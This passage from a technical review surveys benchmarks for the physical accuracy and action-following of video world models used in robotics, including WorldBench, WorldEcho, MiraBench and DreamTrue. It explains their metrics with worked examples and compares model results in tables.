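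As of 16 September 2026, the model in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) had the highest score of the 17 models on the corrected benchmark, at 45.5%. In the same paper, adding captions about a scene's physics raised the scores of Wan2.2 and LingBot-Video more than adding ordinary captions did.

### Asking people or a trained judge

Using a judge avoids the problem of the single reference, because a judge can accept several different outcomes. For PhyGround, Lin and colleagues had 459 people rate videos from eight models. The raters gave separate scores for 13 physical laws, checking, for example, whether a liquid keeps its volume and whether shadows match the light. When the researchers split the ratings in half, the models ranked almost identically in both halves.

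Each of the 250 prompts states the expected result. For example, "A ball rolls across a table" becomes a prompt in which the ball also reaches the edge and falls off. This makes the ratings more consistent, but a high score then shows that a model can depict a result stated in the prompt, not that it would have predicted that result.

Human ratings are expensive, so Lin and colleagues used them to train an open judge, PhyJudge-9B. Its average scores deviated from the human ones by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge with accurate averages can still misjudge many individual videos, because scores that are too high offset scores that are too low.

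WorldPhy applies this approach to robots. Each of its 300 tasks consists of a starting image and an instruction. A judge passes or fails the video on six physical criteria and on whether it follows the instruction. All 13 models received their two lowest scores for contact (whether objects move because something touches them) and for support and motion (whether objects hover, or fall at the wrong speed). The three best models passed these two criteria only 83% to 86% of the time. In one typical failure, an object rises while the gripper closes on empty space.

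The judge is itself weak on these criteria. On a balanced set of human ratings, where guessing would be right about half the time, it was right 73.7% of the time overall, but only 69.5% for contact and 65.8% for support and motion. General models were no better overall, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 71.1% and GPT-6 Astra at 66.8%. The judged models' weakness in contact and support is plausible because all 13 share it, but small differences between them on these criteria mean little.

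People also disagree about the physics in videos. In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated videos of the same experiment. Two annotators put a pair of videos in the same order only 56.6% of the time, counting matching ties as agreement. A vision-language model agreed with the human order in 43.4% of pairs, and the paper's own measurement software agreed in 51.6%.

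### Measuring the motion

A falling ball shows how direct measurement works. Software marks the ball in every frame and records the centre of the marked area. It then fits the curve for constant acceleration to those positions:

y(t) = y₀ + v₀t + ½at²

Here y is the distance below a fixed point, t is time, y₀ and v₀ are the starting position and speed, and a is the acceleration.

Suppose that in five successive frames the ball is 0, 10, 40, 90 and 160 pixels below its starting point. It moves 10, 30, 50 and 70 pixels between frames, so each step is 20 pixels longer than the last. To convert this to metres and seconds, multiply by the square of the frame rate f and divide by the number of pixels per metre, k:

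a = 20 × f² / k

At 10 frames per second and 400 pixels per metre, the acceleration a is 20 × 100 / 400 = 5 metres per second squared. Gravity is 9.81 metres per second squared, so the ball accelerates at about half the correct rate. Real tracking is noisy, so researchers fit a curve to all the positions instead of relying on a few steps.

The result depends on three conditions:

- **Scale.** An object of known size must show how many pixels make a metre at the ball's distance from the camera. An error of 10% in k changes the result by about 10%.
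- **Frame rate.** It enters as a square, so errors count double. If the same five frames were meant for playback at 14 frames per second, a would be 9.8 and the prediction would be almost perfect.
- **A fixed camera.** If the camera tilts down to follow the ball, the ball moves less in the image and seems to fall more slowly. Software can correct for this only if it can work out how the camera moved.

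Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldBench*, designed experiments that meet these conditions. They filmed 51 falling and thrown objects in front of a checkerboard with squares of known size, keeping each object at a constant, measured distance from the camera. In the real recordings, the method gave a free-fall acceleration of 9.78 ± 0.38 m/s², close to the known value of 9.8 m/s², so it works. They then gave models the start of each recording and measured the object's motion in the generated continuation. The table shows the average free-fall acceleration for NVIDIA's models and its spread.

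| Model | Filmed scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 1, autoregressive | 4.22 ± 3.71 | 10.83 ± 2.93 |
| Cosmos 1, diffusion | 3.51 ± 1.91 | 7.53 ± 3.67 |
| Cosmos 2, 2 billion parameters | 8.93 ± 4.79 | 4.29 ± 5.06 |
| Cosmos 2, 14 billion parameters | 8.43 ± 3.48 | 4.23 ± 6.74 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion parameters | 4.78 ± 4.47 | 10.49 ± 3.93 |

Some of the averages are close to 9.81 m/s², but videos from the same model vary so much that one may show an object falling at half the correct acceleration and another at one and a half times. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that models do about equally well on filmed and simulated scenes. For gravity, however, Cosmos 2 is closer to the correct value in filmed scenes, while Cosmos 2.5 is closer in simulated ones.

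Models that start from a single image did worse. In the simulated scenes, Wan2.2 averaged 1.16 and LTX-2 averaged 0.57. A value of 1.16 would be correct for a video slowed to about a third of normal speed, and a still image doesn't show how fast the video should play. Slow motion can't explain CogVideoX's average of −0.23, which corresponds to a slight upward acceleration.

WorldBench tests one physical concept at a time. For viscosity, its creators dropped a steel ball into glycerine, corn syrup and honey. Honey is about 12 times as viscous as glycerine, but the models barely distinguished the liquids. The models did better with friction, usually showing more of it for rubber than for plastic.

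WorldBench also has tests that compare the outlines of objects with those in a reference video. On its filmed scenes, the Cosmos models scored highest where one object supports another. This seems to contradict WorldPhy, but the two measures differ. An outline in roughly the right place gets a high overlap score even if the object briefly hovers, whereas a video with hovering fails WorldPhy's test.

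### Tests that need no ruler

Gao, Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by testing ratios. A ball thrown at 45 degrees should reach a height equal to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, however many pixels represent a metre. Two pendulums of equal length but different weight should take the same time to swing, whatever the frame rate. A rolling ball's speed should equal its rate of rotation times its radius, and the unknown scales of length and time cancel.

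However, these tests miss some errors. The ball in the worked example falls 10, 40, 90 and 160 pixels, a ratio of 1:4:9:16. It therefore passes a test of whether distance grows with the square of time, even though its acceleration may be half that of gravity.

The Last Exam consists of 40 tasks covering mechanics, light, liquids, melting, magnetism and more. Each of eight models made four videos per task, 1,280 in all. A vision-language model first checks that the objects remain identifiable and the event is visible, giving a consistency score C out of 100. Software then measures the physics, giving a score P. The total is

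S = 0.15 · C + 0.85 · P

except that P counts as zero if C is below 80. On 480 animations computed from the correct equations, the measuring software gave an average of 97.5, so low scores are not simply the result of a faulty ruler. Generated video is messier than animation, though, and the software may lose track of objects more often.

The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76. All eight models scored above 93 on water settling at the same level in connected vessels, where the correct video is almost a still picture. Scores for free fall averaged 26.61, even though every video passed the consistency check. That check alone contributed 12 to 15 points, so the physics score must have averaged only about 14 to 17. No model earned any physics points for ice melting with a stone inside it.

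### How the open-weight models ranked

The table lists the overall scores of open-weight models on three benchmarks, with the best closed model for comparison. The Last Exam is scored out of 100, WorldPhy out of 7 and PhyGround out of 5.

| Model | Last Exam | WorldPhy | PhyGround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed model | 57.76 (Seedance 2.5) | 6.60 (Kling 3.0) | 3.28 (Veo 3.1) |
| MiniMax H3 | 54.89 | 6.56 | – |
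| Cosmos 3 | 42.46 (Super) | 4.93 | – |
| Wan2.2, larger version | 35.66 | 6.26 | 3.28 |
| LingBot-Video | 32.25 | – | – |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 31.97 | 5.47 | – |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | – | 4.90 | 2.63 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, 14 billion | – | – | 2.91 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, 2 billion | – | – | 2.58 |
| CogVideoX1.5 | 18.81 | 1.10 | – |

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones on all three benchmarks. MiniMax H3 is the best open-weight model and CogVideoX1.5 the worst on both benchmarks that include them. Cosmos 3 beats Wan2.2 in the Last Exam but trails it in WorldPhy, even though WorldPhy is about robots and NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on robot recordings. WorldPhy's ranking doesn't give a size, so the two benchmarks may have tested different versions.

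These three benchmarks test video generators on an image and a text prompt, without a robot's actions. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about action-conditioned models such as DreamDojo or GigaWorld-1, even where those models were built on a generator in the table. RoboJEPA predicts features rather than video, so the benchmarks can't score it without its separate decoder.

### Learned laws or matched appearances?

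A model might predict a fall correctly because it has learned how gravity works, or because it was trained on many similar falls. Kang, Yue and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by training video models on simple simulations of moving and colliding objects (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024). They generated the training data themselves, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on.

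The models predicted motion perfectly for cases like those in training. For new combinations of familiar elements, performance improved as the researchers scaled up the experiment. The models failed when a quantity lay outside the training range, and scaling up did not solve this. Kang and colleagues call the behaviour "case-based" because the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a rule. Which example counted as closest depended most on colour, which has no effect on how an object moves, then on size, speed and shape, in that order.

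Those models were trained only on simple shapes, while today's video generators are trained on vastly more. More data could lead a model to learn the law, or it could just mean that more cases closely match a training example. Outsiders can rarely tell which without the training data.

Recent work has therefore looked for situations that are possible but unusual. *Dreaming in Distribution* (Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,487 videos of accidents and cooking mistakes and cut each one at the moment the mishap became unavoidable. Without further guidance, video models tended to turn the scene back into a routine one. For example, a child who had begun to stumble might keep running. When a second AI system used the same opening frames to describe the coming mishap in the prompt, the videos came closer to what had happened, so the models could generate the mishap but were unlikely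 to predict it unaided.

This makes any test with a detailed prompt harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that when a generated apple falls, it can be unclear whether the model inferred the motion or followed the text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* by varying the prompt. They simulated 50 chain reactions, in which one object strikes another and sets off further events, and tested nine open models. With a prompt that described only the starting scene, the overlap between generated and correct motion averaged 0.194 when only location counted and 0.043 when timing counted too. Describing the whole chain reaction helped the models show the right events but improved the accuracy of the motion much less.

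Other benchmarks have found similar problems. *PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested balance, levers and inertia, and found that models relied on appearance and often violated basic mechanics. In *Apple-π* (2026), a set of 400 mechanics problems, the best video model scored 0.473 out of 1, and problems that combined several laws were generally harder than those with one. Part of that score depends on whether the model can write the right formula into the video. Wan2.2 scored 0.009 on this part, which is poor evidence of how well its videos obey physics, since a model could show motion correctly without being able to write the formula.

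The spread in WorldBench's gravity measurements is probably the strongest evidence that the models have not learned physical laws. A model that had learned a constant acceleration, and could infer a scene's scale and speed from its opening frames, should produce similar values every time. The Cosmos models were given those frames, but their values still varied widely. The survey *World Models* (2026) similarly concludes that video models capture regularities consistent with physics, such as objects falling downward, but do not enforce the laws.

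All this evidence comes from the videos the models produce, and none of these benchmarks examines the models' activations. The taxi network described in the first section also made many errors, yet Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map inside it. Similarly, a video model could in principle represent gravity well but lose accuracy when it generates the frames.

Predictions that only match appearances may be good enough when a robot handles ordinary cups on ordinary tables. They are least reliable in the unusual cases that a developer would most like to try in a model first, such as a cup that has just begun to tip or one full of honey.

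## Do the predictions follow the robot's actions, including actions that fail?

The physics benchmarks above gave video generators an image and a text prompt. A robot developer also needs to know whether a prediction changes in the right way when the action changes. To test this, an evaluator gives the model several actions from the same starting state and compares each prediction with what that action really does. If a low push slides the cup and a push at the rim tips it, the model should predict sliding for the first and tipping for the second.

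This test requires the true result of every action from the same starting state. Nobody can put a real cup back in exactly the same place, so researchers mostly use a physics simulator, which can restore a state exactly. Because the simulator's state is fully known, the test is also easier than working out what would have happened in a particular past episode, where part of the state is unknown.

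Comparing predictions with unseen demonstrations is not enough to show that a model follows the robot's actions, because the model could score well by ignoring the command and predicting what a skilled operator usually does in such a scene.

### Why a model can ignore the action

In most robot recordings, someone is doing the task well. An image of a gripper approaching a cup nearly always precedes an image of a lifted cup, so a model can predict the lift from the image alone, and the command adds little. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, express this idea by splitting the prediction into two factors:

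p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) × p_residual(v | o, a)

Here v is the predicted video, o is the starting image, a is the action, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior describes what usually follows such an image, mostly successes, and the residual describes what the action adds.

Suppose 95% of the recordings that begin with a certain image end with the cup lifted. The developer enters a command that closes the gripper beside the cup, and the residual weights failure four times as heavily as success. The weights are 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for success and 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 for failure, so the model shows a lifted cup in 0.95 / 1.15, or 83%, of its videos. Failure would become the more likely prediction only if the residual weighted it more than 19 times as heavily as success.

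The split is a hypothesis about the network's behaviour; the network doesn't compute the two factors separately. The hypothesis would explain why more demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because they strengthen the prior without showing what unusual commands do. It also fits the Stanford OpenWAM experiment described earlier, in which a predictor trained on varied actions matched actions to outcomes far more often than one trained only on successful demonstrations.

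### Measuring the gripper's path

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, built a benchmark called WorldEcho for this purpose. It uses RoboTwin, a simulator with a two-armed robot, and contains 1,750 queries over 50 tasks. Each query is a starting state and a sequence of actions, and the simulator's replay of those actions supplies the correct video, whether or not the task succeeds. The queries fall into five categories:

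- **Demonstrated action.** The expert's own actions for that starting state.
- **Cross-state replay.** An expert's actions from a different starting state, which may now miss the object.
- **Local perturbation.** The expert's actions with small changes.
- **Policy rollout.** Actions chosen by a trained policy, including its mistakes.
- **Feasible-space sampling.** Actions drawn from everything the robot can physically do.

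All but the demonstrated actions are off-expert actions, meaning valid actions unlike those in the successful demonstrations.

The scoring has two stages. To pass the first, a visual gate, a video must be sharp enough and show smooth motion, visible end effectors, and arms that stay intact. A vision-language model checks the arms, and automatic measures check the rest.

An inverse dynamics model then estimates the position and orientation of each end effector from every frame. On the simulator's videos, its estimates were off by an average of 3.28 millimetres and 1.42 degrees. It may be less accurate on generated videos, which contain distortions that the simulator never produces.

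For one predicted frame and one correct frame, the discrepancy is

d = √( w_p² · ‖p̂ − p‖² + w_R² · φ² )

where p̂ and p are the predicted and correct positions, φ is the angle between the two orientations, and w_p and w_R set how much position and rotation count. A procedure called dynamic time warping then pairs the frames of the two videos in order, letting one video run ahead of the other where that improves the match. The path error D is the average discrepancy over these pairs and over both arms. Chen and colleagues express it in metres, with rotation converted to an equivalent distance.

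The pairing gives only a small penalty to a correct movement that appears slightly late. That is reasonable for judging whether a model follows a command, but it can hide errors in the timing of contact, which matter when a gripper has to close around a cup.

The main score, the gated error, is D if the video passes the visual gate and a fixed 0.3 if it doesn't. To check the path error, the team asked people to rate how well 40 videos followed their actions. The ratings fell as the error rose, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The visual gate is more lenient than people. In samples of 15 videos per check, it rejected only 50% to 80% of the videos that most raters rejected.

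### Results on off-expert actions

The team trained six existing models on expert demonstrations from RoboTwin and compared their errors on demonstrated and off-expert actions. For all six, gated error was 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher on off-expert actions. Path error alone rose by 0.010 to 0.035 metres, and the share of videos failing the visual gate rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. Some videos therefore failed visually, while others looked fine but showed the wrong movement.

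Incorrectly predicted movements are harder to notice when they look plausible. In one example, a policy failed to pick up a cup and empty it into a bin. In the simulator, the cup stayed standing with its contents inside, but the world model, given the same actions, showed the robot lifting the cup and pouring.

The table gives average errors over all five categories. "Wider coverage" means the team also trained the model on simulated off-expert actions. WorldSync is the team's own model.

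| Model | Gated error, demonstrations only | Gated error, wider coverage | Path error, demonstrations only | Path error, wider coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSync | – | 0.0234 | – | 0.0176 |
| DreamDojo | 0.0313 | 0.0237 | 0.0210 | 0.0151 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.0379 | 0.0293 | 0.0266 | 0.0210 |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 0.0551 | 0.0445 | 0.0190 | 0.0127 |
| LingBot-VA | 0.0572 | 0.0446 | 0.0473 | 0.0340 |
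| Motus | 0.0708 | 0.0371 | 0.0548 | 0.0292 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 0.0989 | 0.0799 | 0.0572 | 0.0419 |

DreamDojo did much better than the newer Cosmos 3, with a gated error of 0.0313 against 0.0989. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 40,000 updates and tested them on the same queries. More than half of the gap comes from the visual gate, which 17.5% of Cosmos 3's videos failed, compared with 3.7% of DreamDojo's. Cosmos 3's path error was also almost three times as large.

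The two models started from different kinds of checkpoint, so the result doesn't show which model family is better. The DreamDojo checkpoint had already been trained further to follow the commands of one humanoid robot, while Cosmos 3 started from the general Nano model. The fine-tuning may also have suited Nano poorly. Nano's videos had a PSNR of only 14.5 decibels here, compared with 25.5 in NVIDIA's own test on DROID, although the two tests use different scenes.

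The size of the penalty also affects the ranking. Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest path error, but 12.9% of its videos failed the gate when it was trained only on demonstrations. Each failure counts as an error of 0.3, so failures account for about 0.039 of its gated error of 0.0551. A developer who can detect and discard broken videos might prefer Cosmos-Predict2.5 to DreamDojo.

Picture scores worked better in this test than the previous section might suggest. PSNR and path error rank the six existing models trained with wider coverage in the same order. The reference video here shows the result of the same action, so a gripper in the wrong place lowers the score. Much of the weakness of picture scores may therefore come from the choice of test actions, since a benchmark made only of demonstrations contains few unusual commands that a model could get wrong.

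WorldEcho measures where the robot goes but not what happens to the objects. It would therefore not detect the error if a model moved the gripper exactly as commanded and showed it closing on empty space, but then showed the cup rising anyway.

### Optimism bias

Yang and colleagues call this tendency *optimism bias* and designed MiraBench to measure it. Let Y be 1 if a predicted video v̂ shows the robot achieving its goal g, and 0 otherwise. The optimism bias of a model is

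OB = E[ Y(v̂, g) ], taken over actions that would really fail

where E is the average over scenes, goals and kinds of failure. If a model shows success after seven out of 20 failing actions, its optimism bias is 35%. Yang and colleagues report the complement, which they call failure preservation.

To create failing actions, they altered successful ones in six ways:

- **Weak grip.** Halve the hand's commands from 40% of the way through the movement.
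- **Early release.** Reduce the hand's commands almost to zero while the robot is carrying the object.
- **Slip while carrying.** Shift the hand's commands forward in time, so that it opens before the arm arrives.
- **Shaking.** Make the arms oscillate during contact.
- **Tilted wrist.** Rotate the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees, during the grasp.
- **Overshoot.** Enlarge the arm's approach movement by 30%.

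Yang and colleagues assume that every altered action fails and do not compare the predictions with a replay. A hand with a weaker grip might still hold a light object, and they would count a model that correctly showed this as biased.

MiraBench covers 12 model configurations, six that take motor commands and six that take text. In the table, "GR1" marks models trained further on recordings of the humanoid robot GR-1. "Object consistency" measures whether the object keeps its shape, material, size and colour. "Normal tasks" is the share of unaltered tasks that are completed in the predicted video. Optimism bias is 100 minus the published failure-preservation score.

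| Model | Input | Object consistency | Normal tasks | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Commands | 21.3 | 14% | 51.3% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion | Commands | 38.7 | 18% | 87.2% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | Commands | 43.3 | 92% | 76.9% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 billion | Commands | 53.0 | 92% | 87.2% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 2 billion | Commands | 30.5 | 68% | 82.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | Commands | 30.3 | 54% | 84.6% |
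| Cosmos-GR1, 14 billion | Text | 10.3 | 76% | 69.2% |
| Wan2.1, 14 billion | Text | 51.7 | 58% | 12.8% |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion | Text | 65.2 | 92% | 43.6% |
| Happy Horse (closed) | Text | 92.0 | 96% | 43.6% |
| WanX (closed) | Text | 77.2 | 70% | 53.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni (closed) | Text | 85.7 | 100% | 64.1% |

Every configuration shows some optimism bias, and all six that receive motor commands have a bias rate above 50%. Models that generate good-looking video can still be biased. Kling 3.0 Omni completed every normal task and kept objects consistent, but it was more biased than Wan2.1, whose objects changed far more often.

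In all three pairs of models that differ only in size, the 14-billion-parameter version had the higher bias rate. The published percentages are consistent with about 39 test cases per model. With so few cases, only the original DreamDojo's increase, from 51.3% to 87.2%, is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

Further training on GR-1 recordings raised the smaller DreamDojo's completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92%, and its optimism bias rose from 51.3% to 76.9%. The larger version improved similarly on normal tasks while its bias stayed at 87.2%. Under the split into prior and residual, these results are expected if the extra training mainly strengthens the prior.

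The models that receive text had an easier test because the prompt describes the failure. In one prompt, the robot tries to pick up an apple "using only 0.1 newton of grip force", and in another it releases the apple too early. A model that receives commands has to infer the failure from numbers. The difference between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that text-conditioned models understand actions better. The easier test also makes Kling's 64.1% more striking.

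The automatic judge can also be wrong, because it compares late frames of the normal and altered predictions instead of checking directly for success. It counts a model as biased if most of those frames look the same, so a model that fails in the same way both times counts as biased, while one whose videos vary at random may appear unbiased. The judge agreed with people on 87.8% of clear cases. But for Happy Horse, it flagged only a third of the predictions that people considered biased, so that model's true bias rate may be higher than 43.6%.

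Yang and colleagues also ran a pilot study with human raters, but its figures conflict, so the main results are the safer source. They give Happy Horse's optimism bias as 35.7% in a table and 62.1% in the text. The table also gives 15.0% for the larger DreamDojo, although they describe that model as substantially biased. The column may be mislabeled, because its figures for the two DreamDojo models are close to the shares of failures those models preserve in the main results.

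### How optimism changes a policy's score

Suppose a developer estimates a policy's success rate by running it in a world model. If the policy truly succeeds with probability s, and the model shows a share b of the failures as successes, the apparent success rate is

A = s + b(1 − s)

If a world model shows 35% of failures as successes (b = 35%), a policy that succeeds 40% of the time appears to succeed 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 61% of the time, and one that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 87% of the time. The weaker policy gains 21 percentage points and the stronger one gains seven, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 26.

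The order stays the same only if b is similar for both policies. If the weaker policy fails in a way the model almost always misses, such as a slightly loose grip, its b might be 80%. It would then appear to succeed 88% of the time and rank above the better policy.

A model can also show real successes as failures. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error. They ran four policies on three simulated tasks for a total of 240 episodes; 96 succeeded and 144 failed. They then gave each episode's actions to two world models and had people judge whether the predicted videos showed success.

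| World model | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Apparent success rate (true rate 40.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 (18%) | 13 of 96 (14%) | 45.4% |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 (8%) | 11 of 96 (11%) | 40.4% |

These rates are much lower than those in MiraBench, but they come from different models and from failures that policies produced naturally. DreamTrue misjudged 23 episodes, but its overall rate is almost exactly right, partly because it made nearly as many errors in one direction as in the other. These errors would be less likely to cancel out for a policy that fails far more often than it succeeds. The correct answers came from a simulator, so these results don't measure agreement with trials on real robots.

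### Training on more kinds of action

The most direct remedy is to train on actions that experts don't take. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding these actions to the training data reduced the gated error and the path error of all six existing models. Motus improved most, with its gated error falling from 0.0708 to 0.0371. But the added data came from the same four off-expert categories as the test, so these results don't show how well the models would handle other kinds of unusual actions.

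When the team added the four categories to the training data one at a time, the error fell at every step, and it fell most when they added actions chosen by a policy. They tried only one order, so the experiment does not establish that policy actions are the most valuable kind. But these actions are easy to collect, because every test of a policy produces some.

WorldSync adds two training signals to this data. The *intervention-effect loss* uses pairs of recordings, A and B, that start from the same image and instruction but continue with different actions. The model starts both predictions from the same random noise ε, so only the action differs. With the flow-matching convention used for DreamDojo, the correct velocities are ε − x_A and ε − x_B, where x_A and x_B are the latents of the two real futures. Subtracting one from the other removes the noise, and the loss is

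L = ‖ (u_A − u_B) − (x_B − x_A) ‖²

where u_A and u_B are the model's outputs for the two actions.

Suppose a single latent number should be 2 after action A and 5 after action B, and the noise value is −1. The correct velocities are −3 and −6, so the model's two outputs should differ by 3. If the model ignores the action, its outputs differ by 0, and the loss is 3² = 9 whatever the output is.

Ordinary flow matching also penalizes such a model, but it adds up errors over the whole picture, most of which does not depend on the action. In the intervention-effect loss, errors common to both predictions cancel, such as a table texture that is equally wrong in both, so the loss concentrates on what the action changes.

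The other signal comes from a small additional network, the Action-Forcing Expert. Its input is the video network's internal features, without the action, and it predicts how each end effector moves. Training adjusts the video network to make these predictions possible, so its features must contain information about the robot's movement. Developers remove the additional network after training.

The team measured each part on ten tasks:

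| Training | Gated error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.0352 | 0.0314 |
| Wider coverage | 0.0264 | 0.0204 |
| Wider coverage and Action-Forcing Expert | 0.0232 | 0.0172 |
| Wider coverage and intervention-effect loss | 0.0214 | 0.0176 |
| All three | 0.0193 | 0.0138 |

Wider coverage alone reduced the path error by 35%, and adding both signals reduced the remaining error by about a third. But on the full benchmark, WorldSync's gated error of 0.0234 is nearly the same as DreamDojo's 0.0237 with wider coverage, and DreamDojo has the lower path error. WorldSync started from a general video generator with no robot training, so the extra signals may partly make up for its lack of DreamDojo's pretraining on human video. The team did not add the signals to DreamDojo, which would have shown whether the benefits combine.

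How the action enters the network also affects how closely the predictions follow it. Chen and colleagues built nine versions of one model that differed only in this way and tested them on four tasks. The version that adds the action to the noise-level signal, as DreamDojo does, had a path error of 0.0330. A version that gives each block of the network its own action-dependent adjustments had an error of 0.0137. Three versions that drew the gripper's planned path into the camera image had errors between 0.0318 and 0.0342, so drawing the path did not help much in this comparison.

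### Does better action following help a policy?

Chen and colleagues first tried to use Ctrl-World to reproduce VLAW, the method that alternates between retraining a policy and retraining a world model. On one simulated task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% after one round and to 14% after two. They traced the problem to imagined rollouts in which the robot made no real progress or its movement didn't match the commands.

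The team then added two filters, one for progress and one for whether the movement matched the commands, and compared WorldSync with Ctrl-World on another task. Of 3,000 imagined rollouts in the first round, 553 from WorldSync passed both filters, compared with 452 from Ctrl-World, so the team discarded more than four fifths of the rollouts even with the better model.

| Task | Before practice | After practice in Ctrl-World | After practice in WorldSync |
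|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying a cup into a bin (simulated) | 52% | 57% | 65% |
| Stacking cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 72% | 64% | 88% |

The simulated result comes from 100 trials and each real one from 25, so a 12-point difference on a real task is only three trials. The consistent direction across five tasks is more convincing than any single result. But the team trained Ctrl-World only on demonstrations, while WorldSync had both the wider data and the new training signals, so the comparison can't show how much of the policy's gain came from the signals.

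### Learning from visible mistakes

WorldSync requires the real outcome of each unusual action, which is easy to get in a simulator but harder to get on a real robot. DreamTrue avoids this requirement by relying on mistakes that can be recognized without knowing the real outcome. For example, a video must be wrong if the gripper misses a cup and the cup rises anyway.

Li and colleagues call their method counterfactual post-training. It has four steps:

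1. Take a recorded movement, shift the final position and orientation of the gripper, and compute a feasible path from the original start to the new end.
2. Have the world model generate several videos of the result.
3. Score each video with a reward model, a vision-language model trained on 31,600 videos, which estimates the probability of defects in the robot, the objects and their interaction.
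4. Use reinforcement learning to make videos with fewer defects more probable than the others in the group.

For unaltered recordings, the training also rewards similarity to the real video, which keeps the model from drifting away from what cameras see.

Three people judged each model's videos of 160 altered actions without knowing which model had produced them. DreamTrue's post-training reduced the share of videos with interaction defects from 48.12% to 6.25%, and the share with object defects from 31.88% to 3.12%. DreamDojo had interaction defects in 16.25% of its videos and GE-Sim 2.0 in 7.50%. With only 160 videos per model, the difference between GE-Sim 2.0 and DreamTrue could easily be due to chance.

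Post-training hardly changed the gripper's path. DreamTrue scored 0.8735 before post-training and 0.8831 after it, where 1 is perfect agreement with the commanded path. The original model followed commands better than any of the other models tested, yet it made interaction errors in almost half its videos. A model can get a good path score like WorldEcho's and still predict very poorly what happens to the objects.

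In the 240-episode policy test, DreamTrue's success-rate estimates were off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for Ctrl-World. Each estimate came from ten episodes. Li and colleagues did not report DreamTrue's average error before post-training, so some of its advantage may come from other features, such as more accurate camera calibration, rather than from post-training.

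The reward model can penalize only what looks wrong, so it would not penalize a video that shows a cup sliding smoothly for three centimetres when the real cup would slide six. It also works from images alone, so when the gripper hides the cup, it may reward a plausible but false outcome.

### Models that predict features

Joint-embedding models can have a similar problem, which is harder to see because they produce no video. These models learn the features they predict, so a model can reduce its error either by predicting what the action changes or by leaving it out of the features.

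*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) tests a predictor in a small simulated system, with one term for what happens without an action and another for the action's effect. After ordinary training on recorded futures, the action term was only about 3% as large as the other, so the model gave nearly the same prediction for every action.

They then changed the target by restoring the simulator's state at each training step, running a new random sequence of actions and training the model to predict that result. Two action sequences from the same start now had different targets, and the action term grew until it was as large as the other one. When predicting the direction of an unseen movement five steps ahead, this model was right 77% of the time with the correct actions and 64% with wrong ones. A conventional recurrent network trained on the same new targets scored 53% with either set of actions,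 so the new targets were not enough for every design.

A model's predictions can also respond weakly to actions because the images don't show the actions' effects. Subramanian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry*, trained small joint-embedding models in a two-dimensional simulator of soft objects. Changing the command always altered the simulated motion, but in 41.5% of cases the next low-resolution image was identical under both commands, so no model could learn to distinguish those outcomes using the images.

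Subramanian therefore looked separately at the 579 cases with the most visible differences. When the action changed, the predicted features moved only about 7% as far as the correct features in one training run and 15% as far in another. Changing the encoded state instead had a much larger effect on the same predictors, so they could respond to a change in input but made little use of the action. Ordinary prediction error did not reveal the problem. Over four pairs of training runs, models given the action were no more accurate on average than models without it.

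Both studies used toy systems. V-JEPA 2-AC's encoder, unlike theirs, stayed frozen while its action-conditioned predictor trained, so the predictor could not lower its error by changing the features. Its planning on real robots also would have failed if it had predicted nearly the same outcome for every action. Its successes don't establish that it predicts failures correctly, because its planner executes only the actions that look most promising for reaching a goal.

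## Can a world model say what would have happened under a different action?

The tests in the previous section start from a known state and check what each action does. After an accident, an investigator also has a record of how the episode ended. The investigator can use that outcome as evidence about conditions the camera may not have shown, such as how full the cup was, when judging whether a gentler push would have been safe.

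### Three causal questions

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. For a robot and a cup, they are:

- **Prediction:** What will happen next? Someone is operating a robot near a cup, and the model forecasts from past recordings that the cup will slide.
- **Intervention:** What will happen if I act like this? The robot is considering a hard push, and the model forecasts the result.
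- **Counterfactual:** What would have happened in this very episode if I had acted differently? The robot pushed hard and the cup tipped over. Would the same cup have stayed upright after a gentle push?

A world model can accurately predict the outcomes of recorded actions and still be wrong about what a different action would have done. Suppose human operators can feel a cup's weight through the controls and push heavy cups harder, so that every recorded push moves the cup about 10 cm. A model trained on these recordings will predict 10 cm for a hard push. That is accurate when an operator pushes hard, but a robot that pushes a light cup just as hard may knock it off the table. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives two conditions that together rule out this kind of error. The choice of recorded actions must depend only on information the model also receives, plus independent randomness,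 and the recordings must cover the actions being asked about.

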